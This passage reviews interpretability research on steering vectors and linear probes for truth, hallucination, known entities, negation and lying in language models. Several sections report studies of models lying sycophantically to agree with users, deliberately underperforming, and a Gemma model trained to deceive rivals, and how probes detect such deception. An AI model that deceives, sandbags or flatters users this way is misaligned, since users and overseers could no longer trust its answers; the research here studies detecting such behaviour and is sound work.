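Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested how much of a vector for steering between memory and a supplied passage reflects the mere presence of a passage. To build the vector, they selected questions that a model answered correctly without a passage, even when reworded four ways, but gave a false answer to when a passage contained that answer. They then subtracted the average activation for the questions with the passage from the average for the questions alone. Adding this vector pushes the model toward memory, and subtracting it pushes the model toward the passage.

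For comparison, the researchers built vectors in the same way from passages that agreed with the right answer and from irrelevant passages. Without steering, between 16% and 67% of replies matched the model's memory, depending on the test set. The table shows how many percentage points each vector added to that share when they steered toward memory.

| Test set | Gain with conflicting passages | Gain with irrelevant passages | Gain with agreeing passages |
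|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 70.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| MacNoise | 27.3 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
| CounterFact | 18.4 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| MemoTrap | 17.0 | 8.2 | 4.6 |

Lou and colleagues emphasise that the vector from conflicting passages works best on every test set, so it contains something beyond general sensitivity to context. But the vector from irrelevant passages gives between 48% and 82% of that gain, although its examples involve no choice between sources. The vectors also have cosine similarities of about 0.88 to 0.90. The steering toward memory therefore seems to come mostly from the difference between prompts with and without a passage. Steering toward the passage provides better evidence for a specific component, because the comparison vectors had much weaker effects in that direction and slightly reduced the use of the passage on CounterFact.

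The vector also causes errors when no passage conflicts with the model's memory. On questions of this kind that the unsteered model always answered correctly, steering toward memory reduced accuracy to between 81% and 98%, depending on the test set. A vector that only increased reliance on memory should not have changed these answers.

In tests of retrieval-augmented generation, steering toward the passage raised scores on the RGB benchmark by 5 to 20 percentage points across four models, but gains on the CRAG benchmark were only 1.1 to 2.5 points. Lou and colleagues describe the RGB passages as deliberately counterfactual, while those in CRAG may be long, outdated, noisy or only partly relevant. The larger gains thus come from a test that only requires following the passage, whereas CRAG is closer to ordinary use because a model must also judge which parts of the passages to use.

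*TASK Memory* (2026) makes a related criticism of vectors that always favour the context. When an AI agent keeps notes from earlier work, the same note can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to the next, so a vector that always pushes the model toward its notes makes it apply them even when they are irrelevant. For each note and request, the paper's method chooses between a vector for adopting the note and one for not adopting it.

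Conflict datasets also reverse the usual relation between truth and support. In a typical news contrast, the supported claim is true and the unsupported one is false, whereas in a knowledge conflict the supported answer is false and the answer from memory is true. Suppose a model represents support and truth along two perpendicular directions, with equal gaps along each. The difference in (support, truth) would be (1, 1) for the news contrast and (1, −1) for the conflict. These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, although both would be called faithfulness. Passages that are right where the model's memory is outdated would help to separate support from truth. Anand and colleagues motivate their method with such a case, in which a model has not learned of a change of chief executive at Starbucks, but their benchmark consists of false substitutions.

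### Holding the passage constant

If a contrast pair varies only the instruction, the two prompts don't differ in whether a passage is present. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models the same false passage and question twice, once with an instruction to follow the passage and once with an instruction to ignore it. After training Llama 3.1 8B to do this well, they used optimisation, rather than a mean difference, to search for a single direction at layer 16 along which copying the activation's component from one prompt to the other should switch the answer.

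The researchers then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to +6 for the passage or −6 for memory. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both settings. The trained model got 83% of questions right, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary chat model, which had not had the special training. Because only the instruction varied during the search, this is stronger evidence than the other contrasts provide that the model represents which source to use. However, the passages were still false, and the model did better when it could copy the answer than when it had to reason from the passage.

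*That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports similar control in code-writing models, using the mean difference in activations between conflicting and ordinary prompts. The models were easier to steer toward the prompt on tasks where they probably had little relevant knowledge. A vector's effect may therefore depend on how strongly the model already favours the competing answer.

Hedging can also influence whether a model follows the prompt or its own memory. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) varied only how confidently the prompt presented a false claim. One version was "The grass is definitely purple", and the other attributed the claim to an unverified rumour. They built the steering direction from prompts in which the passage agreed with the model's memory, so the contrast did not involve a choice between sources. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding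 the direction when the prompt used the rumour wording raised the rate of following the false claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it when the prompt used the confident wording lowered the rate from 90% to 6%.

So a direction for stated authority can be mistaken for a direction for faithfulness. If supported claims in a dataset tend to be flat assertions and unsupported ones tend to include words like "reportedly", the mean difference will include authority, and steering with it will change how often the model follows its context. Not every expression of confidence has this effect, since changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's choices by only about one percentage point.

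Shih and colleagues also tested whether unsteered models use this direction. They swapped the components along it between matched prompts at eight layers, and report that this reproduced 68% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Their formula adds the effect of raising authority in one prompt to the effect of lowering it in the other, so a complete swap in both would score 200%. Each swap therefore reproduced, on average, 15% to 34% of the effect of authority, still far more than random directions did.

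In another experiment, which used facts about countries and American states, probes detected authority almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995), but changing its representation at a single layer shifted the models' choices by less than four percentage points. A direction can therefore encode how a source presents a claim without much affecting the model's choices.

### How a passage changes the truth direction

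If adding a passage changes how a model represents truth, a truth direction built from isolated statements may not suit a prompt with documents in it. In January 2026, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement they wrote four prompts, which told the model to support or refute the statement, with or without a relevant passage. They recorded the activation just before the answer and labelled each answer true or false according to the facts. The truth vector for statement k is

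v_k = a_k(true answer) − a_k(false answer)

The researchers computed the vector once with the passage and once without it. They then measured the angle between the two vectors and the ratio of their squared lengths.

The angle between the vectors changed across layers in a similar way in every model. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer in the middle layers, but they never coincided. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angle was smallest around layer 15. In later layers, the angle stayed level or grew again. It was consistently larger for passages that contradicted what the model had learned than for passages that agreed with it.

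Any added text might turn the vector somewhat, so comparisons with random text help to interpret the angle. In the last layer of Llama, contradictory passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of random or mismatched text. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge did not turn it significantly further than random text. In the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models, relevant passages often turned the vector less than random text, except when they contradicted the model.

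Adding a passage also tended to lengthen the vector, which means the activations for true and false answers moved further apart. In Llama's last layer, the squared length grew by 20% with contradictory passages and 34% with agreeing ones. With contradictory passages, the squared length grew by 26% in SmolLM3 3B but shrank slightly in the Mistral and Qwen models.

It is less clear that these measurements concern truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors, and

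(−u)·(−w) = u·w

so the angle stays the same, and so does the ratio of lengths. The results would be identical if the researchers had labelled every statement at random. What they measured is how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it on instruction. That difference includes the instruction itself and the coming "Yes" or "No".

The study's steering experiments depend on the labels because they use an average over many statements. With a passage in the prompt, steering along this average could reverse every test answer in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM. In Qwen3 4B, it reversed every answer when the passage agreed with the model's knowledge, but only 11% of answers when the passage contradicted it. But if most statements in a dataset are true, the average still contains part of the difference between "Yes" and "No".

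### The hallucination vector

The hallucination persona vector is built from contrasting instructions rather than contrasting claims. A model answers the same questions under system prompts that encourage inventing facts and under prompts that discourage it. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations over the two sets of replies.

This contrast concerns what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. If asked about a battle that never took place, a model told to fill gaps in its knowledge may describe the commanders and the weather, while a model told to admit those gaps may reply that it knows of no such battle. The replies differ in whether they invent facts, but also in length, specificity, confidence and whether they contain an answer at all. The vector can encode all of these differences, and filtering the replies by how strongly they show hallucination does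 not make them similar in the other respects.

Anthropic found that adding its hallucination vector causes models to fabricate information. However, subtracting the vector does not necessarily make a model more accurate. The model may instead abstain or give shorter, vaguer answers, which would also lower its hallucination rating. Anthropic also found that subtracting persona vectors to undo traits acquired in training reduced scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues saw a similar loss on MMLU with their own hallucination vector.

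Testing the vector on questions the model can answer would be a useful check. An instruction to invent only where knowledge is missing should leave those answers unchanged, so if the vector changes them, it encodes more than a tendency to make up answers the model doesn't know.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Before it writes anything, a model might also represent whether it has the knowledge to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 models, using names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked the model for several facts about each entity. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

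Instead of taking a mean difference, they used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many separate features. For each feature they calculated how often it was active at the last token of a known name and of an unknown name:

separation score = share of known names − share of unknown names

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The researchers scored each feature separately on the four types of entity and selected the one with the highest minimum score. This favours features that work for players, films, cities and songs alike. They found the feature for unknown names in the same way, but subtracted the share of known names from the share of unknown ones.

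The best known-entity and unknown-entity features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while an unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity features were active more often than the known-entity ones on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

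Changing these features changes the model's behaviour. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. It also reduced how much later attention heads attended to the entity's name, including heads that normally retrieve facts about it. Increasing the known-entity feature had the opposite effect on attention. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have linked an existing signal to declining to answer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

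The features may represent familiarity more than knowledge of an answer. A misspelt name and a new song title are both unfamiliar, so neither test separates familiarity from knowledge. The labels also describe entities rather than questions. A model can recognise a basketball player's name but be unable to give his birthplace. A known-entity feature could then encourage a confident wrong answer. Asking for obscure facts about famous people would test this more directly.

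Ferrando and colleagues came closer with another comparison. They excluded questions that a chat model declined to answer, then looked for features whose activation just before the answer differed between correct and incorrect answers. The best one in Gemma 2B predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to reports of undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation, so it may represent the general idea of being unknown. The comparison also counts lucky guesses as correct answers, which may explain part of the overlap between the two groups.

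## Whether truth directions carry over to other kinds of statement

A truth direction built from statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" may separate them by something other than truth, for example whether the city and country match. Negation distinguishes the two properties, because "Paris is not in Japan" is true even though the city and country do not match.

### Negated statements

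Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran this test at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities, then applied them to negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds.

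Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. But polarity alone cannot explain the scores. Every sentence in the negated test set has the same polarity, so a probe that detected only polarity would score about 0.5. The scores fit better with a probe that detects whether the city and the country match.

| Sentence | True? | City and country match? |
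|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

Matching agrees with truth in every affirmative sentence and disagrees with it in every negated one, so a probe for matching, if scored on truth, would score 1 on affirmative sentences and 0 on negated ones.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that models represent truth along two directions. In their account, the activation for a statement is roughly

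h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that kind, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G follows truth. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P follows the product τp, which for the city statements is 1 exactly when the city and the country match.

The mean difference between true and false statements is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Whether the affirmative difference also works on negated statements depends on the sign of

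(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones. If t_G is longer, it ranks them correctly, and if the two have the same length, it cannot separate true negated statements from false ones.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. These figures fit the formula, since the probes' scores were reversed in early layers and correct later. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so the two-direction structure they found seems to be a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed feature of how models represent truth.

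Training on both affirmative and negated statements also solves the problem, because matching then no longer predicts the labels. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models, fitted the two-direction account to Qwen3 32B using statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations. At layer 49, the general direction perfectly separated true from false statements among the affirmative statements and among the negated ones.

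The words alone do not explain such results either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the word sequences in affirmative and negated statements about cities, then tested it on negated statements about translations. Its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. Marks and Tegmark's 2023 mean-difference probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer in two Llama 2 models.

### Statements that take several steps to check

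Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that need more than one fact or calculation. A probe trained on single facts still worked on statements that joined two facts with "and". It also worked on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check without counting, by determining whether both cities are in France.

The probe largely failed on lists of five cities. Training on two-city lists helped little. That probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Even when the training and test lists had the same length, performance dropped once the lists contained three cities. Increasing the length to five made little further difference, so the obstacle seems to be counting itself.

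Arithmetic shows a similar limit. A probe trained on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", scored below 0.65 on equations with three. But a probe trained on single operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 on city statements at layer 25. The probes therefore transferred better from arithmetic to geography than from two operations to three.

The truth direction may not be the cause of these failures. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could judge the statements, and if a model cannot work out a three-step sum before it starts writing, its activations contain no judgement for a probe to find. The researchers reject this explanation for counting because a probe trained on five-city lists reaches 0.82. But that score shows only that the activations contain some information about the answer, which could be a rough estimate of how many cities fit.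 The harder statements are also longer, and the researchers acknowledge that length may contribute.

Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for arithmetic and for counting in longer lists. A researcher who compared these only at one early layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a model has a truth direction for facts but none for arithmetic.

### Asking the model to judge a statement

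In those tests the model only read each statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the probes' directions changed. For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. But the directions of probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another.

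The instruction improved some kinds of transfer. The average score of the single-operation probe on city statements rose from 0.96 to 1.00, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred only weakly before, rose to 0.96. In Gemma models, the probes trained on the counting tasks improved instead. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor in every model.

Control prompts help explain these changes. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those from bare statements. The directions moved when the prompt kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with the meaningless "Green table running bright", but they moved less than with the full prompt, and transfer between tasks did not change in the same way. The cue to answer therefore accounts for some of the change in direction, while the change in transfer also depends on a question about correctness.

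One possible reason the probe transfers between sums and cities is that the model is about to reply when it reaches "Answer:", so its activation there contains the coming "Yes" or "No". Both kinds of question use the same two replies, so a probe that detects the reply would transfer well without detecting a general representation of truth.

### The case against a general truth direction

Probes can also fail to transfer between ordinary question-answering tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that this happens because each task has its own truth direction. They gave models questions from seven datasets, used a language model to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and trained a probe for each dataset on activations at the end of the answer. These labels describe whether the model's own answers are correct, not whether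 statements it reads are true.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes transferred among three datasets of general knowledge questions, but transferred poorly between those datasets and the ones on biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (r = 0.59).

Azizian and colleagues then trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. It still scored much lower than a probe trained on the seventh. Neither a weighted sum of the other six probes nor a more complex nonlinear classifier closed the gap. They conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled.

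The poor transfer is well documented, but some of the geometric evidence is weaker than it looks. A cosine of 0.4 or 0.5 is far above chance in activations with thousands of entries, yet the paper calls pairs of directions with that cosine nearly orthogonal.

The researchers also found that adding the seven probes together works about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. They take this as a sign that the probes are perpendicular, reasoning that overlapping probes would interfere with each other. But probes that point the same way would not interfere. Seven identical probes, for example, add up to a longer version of the same probe.

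Another test used sparse probes, which rely on as few entries of the activation as possible. Probes for different tasks mostly used different entries. This could happen even if the tasks shared a signal, because when several entries carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and which one it uses can vary between datasets.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more severe failure, in which a probe trained on TruthfulQA did worse than guessing on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, with scores between 0.18 and 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, so HaluEval contains a clear signal that the TruthfulQA probe missed or inverted. The two probes' directions had an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08.

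### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that results like these do not rule out a general truth direction. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements of five types:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils.
- Logical, such as a valid or invalid inference.
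- Fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*.
- Ethical, where the model's reply judges whether an action is wrong.

One study averaged activations over the tokens of the model's reply and trained a separate probe on each of five types of statement. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own type and also worked well on the other four; the probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. The probes also worked on some, but not all, existing tests of deception, in which a model lies about insider trading, deliberately underperforms or plays a role.

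The truth directions failed on two other kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its answer to agree with the user. The researchers first asked science and mathematics questions with no hint, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the honest examples, the expert favoured the model's original answer.

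The other was expectation-inverted lying, in which the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers label those honest and label true statements lies. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance.

However, a single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each of them, about as well as the best separate probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even though most probes trained on one dataset do not find it. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues' probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than the probes for individual tasks.

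### What failed transfer does and does not show

A general truth direction can exist even when the directions for different subjects transfer poorly and have low cosine similarity, so Azizian and colleagues are wrong to infer from those results that none exists. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the mean difference between true and false statements is (1, 1) for history and (1, −1) for chemistry. These differences are perpendicular, and the history direction cannot separate the chemistry statements because their average gap along it is 1 − 1 = 0. But along the direction (1, 0), true and false statements differ by 1 on average in both subjects.

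Training a probe only on history statements doesn't penalise it for using a feature that predicts truth in history but not elsewhere. If that feature works as well in history as the general one, the probe learns a mixture of the two. Poor transfer to other topics is therefore evidence only about the direction that training found, and another direction may still generalise. Negation is a real example, where t_G is the general part of the mixture and t_P is the part that changes sign when statements are negated.

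A joint probe's success is also weaker evidence of a shared truth feature than it seems. Suppose the model has separate truth features for history and chemistry, with mean differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A joint probe along (1, 1) still separates true from false statements in both subjects, because it adds the two unrelated signals. Apart from scale, this arrangement is the earlier one rotated by 45 degrees, so the geometry alone cannot show whether the model has one shared feature or two separate ones.

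Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by what it can separate, so by their definition the joint probe establishes a general one. They also suggest that this direction may be a combination of specific directions, partly because steering along it did not make answers more accurate. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions and they trained the probe on only about ten datasets, so a direction that fits every dataset could exist even if the datasets had little in common.

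Performance on a dataset left out of training is more informative, because a probe that merely combined unrelated signals from its training datasets would lack the signal for the new one. Transfer among the five types of truth is therefore better evidence of a shared feature than the joint probe is. Azizian and colleagues' six-dataset probes failed, which suggests that this feature does not extend to correctness in every task, or that six datasets are too few to isolate it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had more success with over 40 datasets and concluded that a universal boundary between truth and falsehood may exist.

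Ying and colleagues removed the part of the activations that linearly predicts truth for one type of statement, then retrained the probes. For the erased type, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own statements, but now transferred to only some of the other types. If all the types had relied on a single direction, removing it would have disabled every probe.

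In another experiment, Ying and colleagues removed the directions that several datasets shared. The remaining directions separated true statements from false ones in one dataset and were close to chance elsewhere. They therefore describe a spectrum, with some directions that work for nearly every kind of truth, some for several kinds and some for only one.

### Truth or the expected answer

In the ordinary datasets a true statement is honest, but in the expectation-inverted one it counts as a lie. To score well on all of these datasets, the joint probe's direction must therefore depend on context as well as literal truth, for example on whether a statement fits the user's request.

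The same ambiguity affects the probes trained only on the five types of truth. For four of those types, the user had asked for a fact, so every true statement was also what the user expected. On expectation-inverted lying, a probe for literal truth would score 0 and a probe for the expected answer would score 1. These probes scored about 0.55, which could mean that they mix the two signals about equally or that neither signal carries over to the new prompt.

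*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial.

On ally trials, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could have learned either. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the required answer must add up to 1, and a very low AUROC for truth means a very high one for the required answer.

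Gemma 2 9B was trained with rewards for deceiving rivals. After this training, a final-layer probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the true value, although the first probe's low score could easily have been mistaken for a sign that they did not.

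Some of the improvement may come from the mixed probe having about twice as many training examples. The mixed probe may also read only a stored copy of the secret value, which the prompt states. In another version, the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it was not simply reading a word copied from the prompt. In that version, the model lied to rivals only part of the time.

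Jayabahu compares the game to negation. In both, the training examples tie truth to another property, and the test examples reverse the link. A probe can learn the other property and still pass every test on new examples that resemble its training data. In one version of the game with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfect on new ally trials, but on rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

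### Comparing probes on the data they classify

Ying and colleagues found that low cosine similarity between probes, the other evidence against a general direction, is a poor guide to whether the probes transfer. The ordinary cosine between their probes was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs where the probes transferred almost perfectly.

This can happen because ordinary cosine similarity gives every direction in activation space equal weight, while activations vary mostly along a few. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 directions. Two probes that differ only along directions in which the data hardly vary will classify nearly every example alike.

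Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For probes w_A and w_B it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. If Σ gives every entry the same variance and no correlation, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine.

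For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. Suppose the activations' first entry has variance 9, their second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The numerator is then 9 − 1 = 8. Each probe's own term is 9 + 1 = 10, so the similarity is 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8.

Four data points with these variances show what the number means.

| Activation | Score from (1, 1) | Score from (1, −1) |
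|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 |
| (−3, −1) | −4 | −2 |

Both probes score the same two points above zero and the same two below. The correlation between their scores is 0.8, the same as their Mahalanobis cosine. The two values are always equal, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the covariance of the probes' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It therefore measures how closely two probes' scores agree on a particular set of examples.

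Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe transfers by comparing it with a probe trained on the target dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false examples, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution and the groups are the same size, then

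AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best possible probe separates the target data very well, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is approximately

cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

The cosine and the AUROC both rise with s and level off at a similar rate, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. At s = 0, 1 and 2, the cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92. The relationship held with an R² above 0.93 in three models, at several layers, and on datasets about gender and general language tasks as well as truth. On the general language tasks, the R² for the ordinary cosine was only 0.06.

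The high R² therefore mainly reflects how linear probes work rather than how models represent truth. It is also of little use for forecasting AUROC, because the calculation needs labelled examples from the target dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. The fit is weaker (R² = 0.79) when the reference probe is a mean difference, which is how most steering directions are made.

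It is useful because it shows that two probes with a low ordinary cosine may still detect the same thing. Likewise, the low cosines between refusal directions, such as the 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, may not mean that the directions encode different things. However, the correction does not show that every truth probe generalises. Azizian and colleagues also measured transfer directly, and a better measure of similarity would not change those scores.

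### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training seems to increase the distance between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lying. In Llama 70B, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. In Llama 8B, it was 0.74 and 0.59. The directions of the truth and sycophancy probes were also more similar to each other in the base models.

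The result depends partly on how the researchers trained the probes. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. The probes detected sycophantic lying poorly even in the base models, so post-training did not create the whole gap.

The label "lying" is also uncertain here. A model that changes its answer after reading that a physics professor disagrees may have changed its judgement, in which case the new answer is not a lie. Llama 70B changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been less confident, as one would expect if it sometimes treated the professor's view as evidence. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, but this does not rule out a change of judgement, because an expert can also persuade a model to give up a correct answer. If the model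 no longer represents its new answer as false, a truth probe should not flag it.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy and other falsehoods have more in common than these scores suggest. In six models, the mean-difference vectors for sycophancy and for false statements had cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.73. Shuffled labels usually gave lower values, but the margin was small in Llama 3.1 8B (0.44 against 0.38). Probes trained on sycophancy scored 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

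Pandey suggests that ordinary probes, like those of Ying and colleagues, learn too many details of one task, while mean differences keep what the tasks share. Pandey's own results do not fit this explanation well, because the probes that scored 0.83 to 0.85 were also trained on full activations by logistic regression, as Ying and colleagues' were.

A likelier explanation is that the two studies used different examples. In Pandey's prompts, the user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks the model whether it is correct. Pandey reads the activations before the model replies, so the contrast is between true and false claims by the user, whether or not the model goes on to agree. It is therefore unsurprising that the direction transfers to other false statements. Ying and colleagues read activations during the reply, when the model is giving an answer it had not chosen before.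 Both studies can be right if models represent a user's mistake much like other false statements but represent their own agreement with it differently.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Pandey's training experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Training two models to disagree with mistaken users reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B, but transfer from sycophancy probes to false statements changed by less than 0.05 AUROC. At least in these models, sycophantic behaviour can change a great deal while the relationship between the two directions stays nearly the same.

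## Detecting a falsehood and steering away from it

The weights of a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be a poor direction to steer along. When Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, they got better results by steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements than along the weights of their trained probes. A probe is trained to tell the two groups apart, so it favours features that vary little within each group, whereas steering moves an activation from one group toward the other, so the gap between the groups matters more.

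### Deriving the best probe

Let d be the mean difference between true and false statements, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, which records how activations vary around their own group's average. A probe w gives each activation h the score w·h. The gap between the two groups' average scores is w·d, and the variance of the scores within a group is w·Σw. A good probe has a large gap relative to the spread, so it should maximise

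J(w) = (w·d)² / (w·Σw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(w·Σw) d = (w·d) Σw

so Σw must be a multiple of d. The length of w does not affect J, which leaves

w = Σ⁻¹d

This is the Fisher discriminant. It equals the mean difference, apart from scale, when activations vary equally in every direction.

Suppose each activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances 4 and 0.25, and the mean difference is (2, 0.5). Dividing each entry by its variance gives a discriminant of (0.5, 2). The two vectors have the same length, and their cosine similarity is 2/4.25, or 0.47. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the discriminant has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the mean difference.

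If the average false statement is at (0, 0) and the average true one is at (2, 0.5), steering by adding the mean difference moves the false average exactly onto the true one. Adding the discriminant instead moves it to (0.5, 2), which covers only a quarter of the gap in the first coordinate and overshoots the true average in the second by three standard deviations. Ordinary text rarely produces activations like that, so the response of later layers is hard to predict.

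A probe can even use an entry that carries no information about truth. If one entry holds a truth signal plus background noise and another holds only the same noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Lowering the second entry would then raise the probe's score without changing the truth signal.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the difference between hallucinated and correct text in three models of about 7 billion parameters was almost entirely a difference in means. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. For linear probes this follows mathematically, because the removal makes the two means equal, so their comparison of probes is more informative. A simple logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and did at least as well as 12 more complex designs. Allowing for the covariance closed about 73% of the gap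 between a one-dimensional classifier and one that used the full activation. The covariance therefore seems mainly to help a probe detect the shift in means, not to supply a second signal.

### Probing and steering at the same side effect

Comparing a probe with a mean difference tests only two directions, and one of them may look better simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, addressed both problems in November 2026. They built a continuous family of directions

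w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

and scaled each to length 1. I is the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. When λ is small, the covariance dominates and the direction is close to a discriminant. When λ is very large, the direction approaches the mean difference. Adding λI also makes the calculation possible, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than the activation has entries has no inverse.

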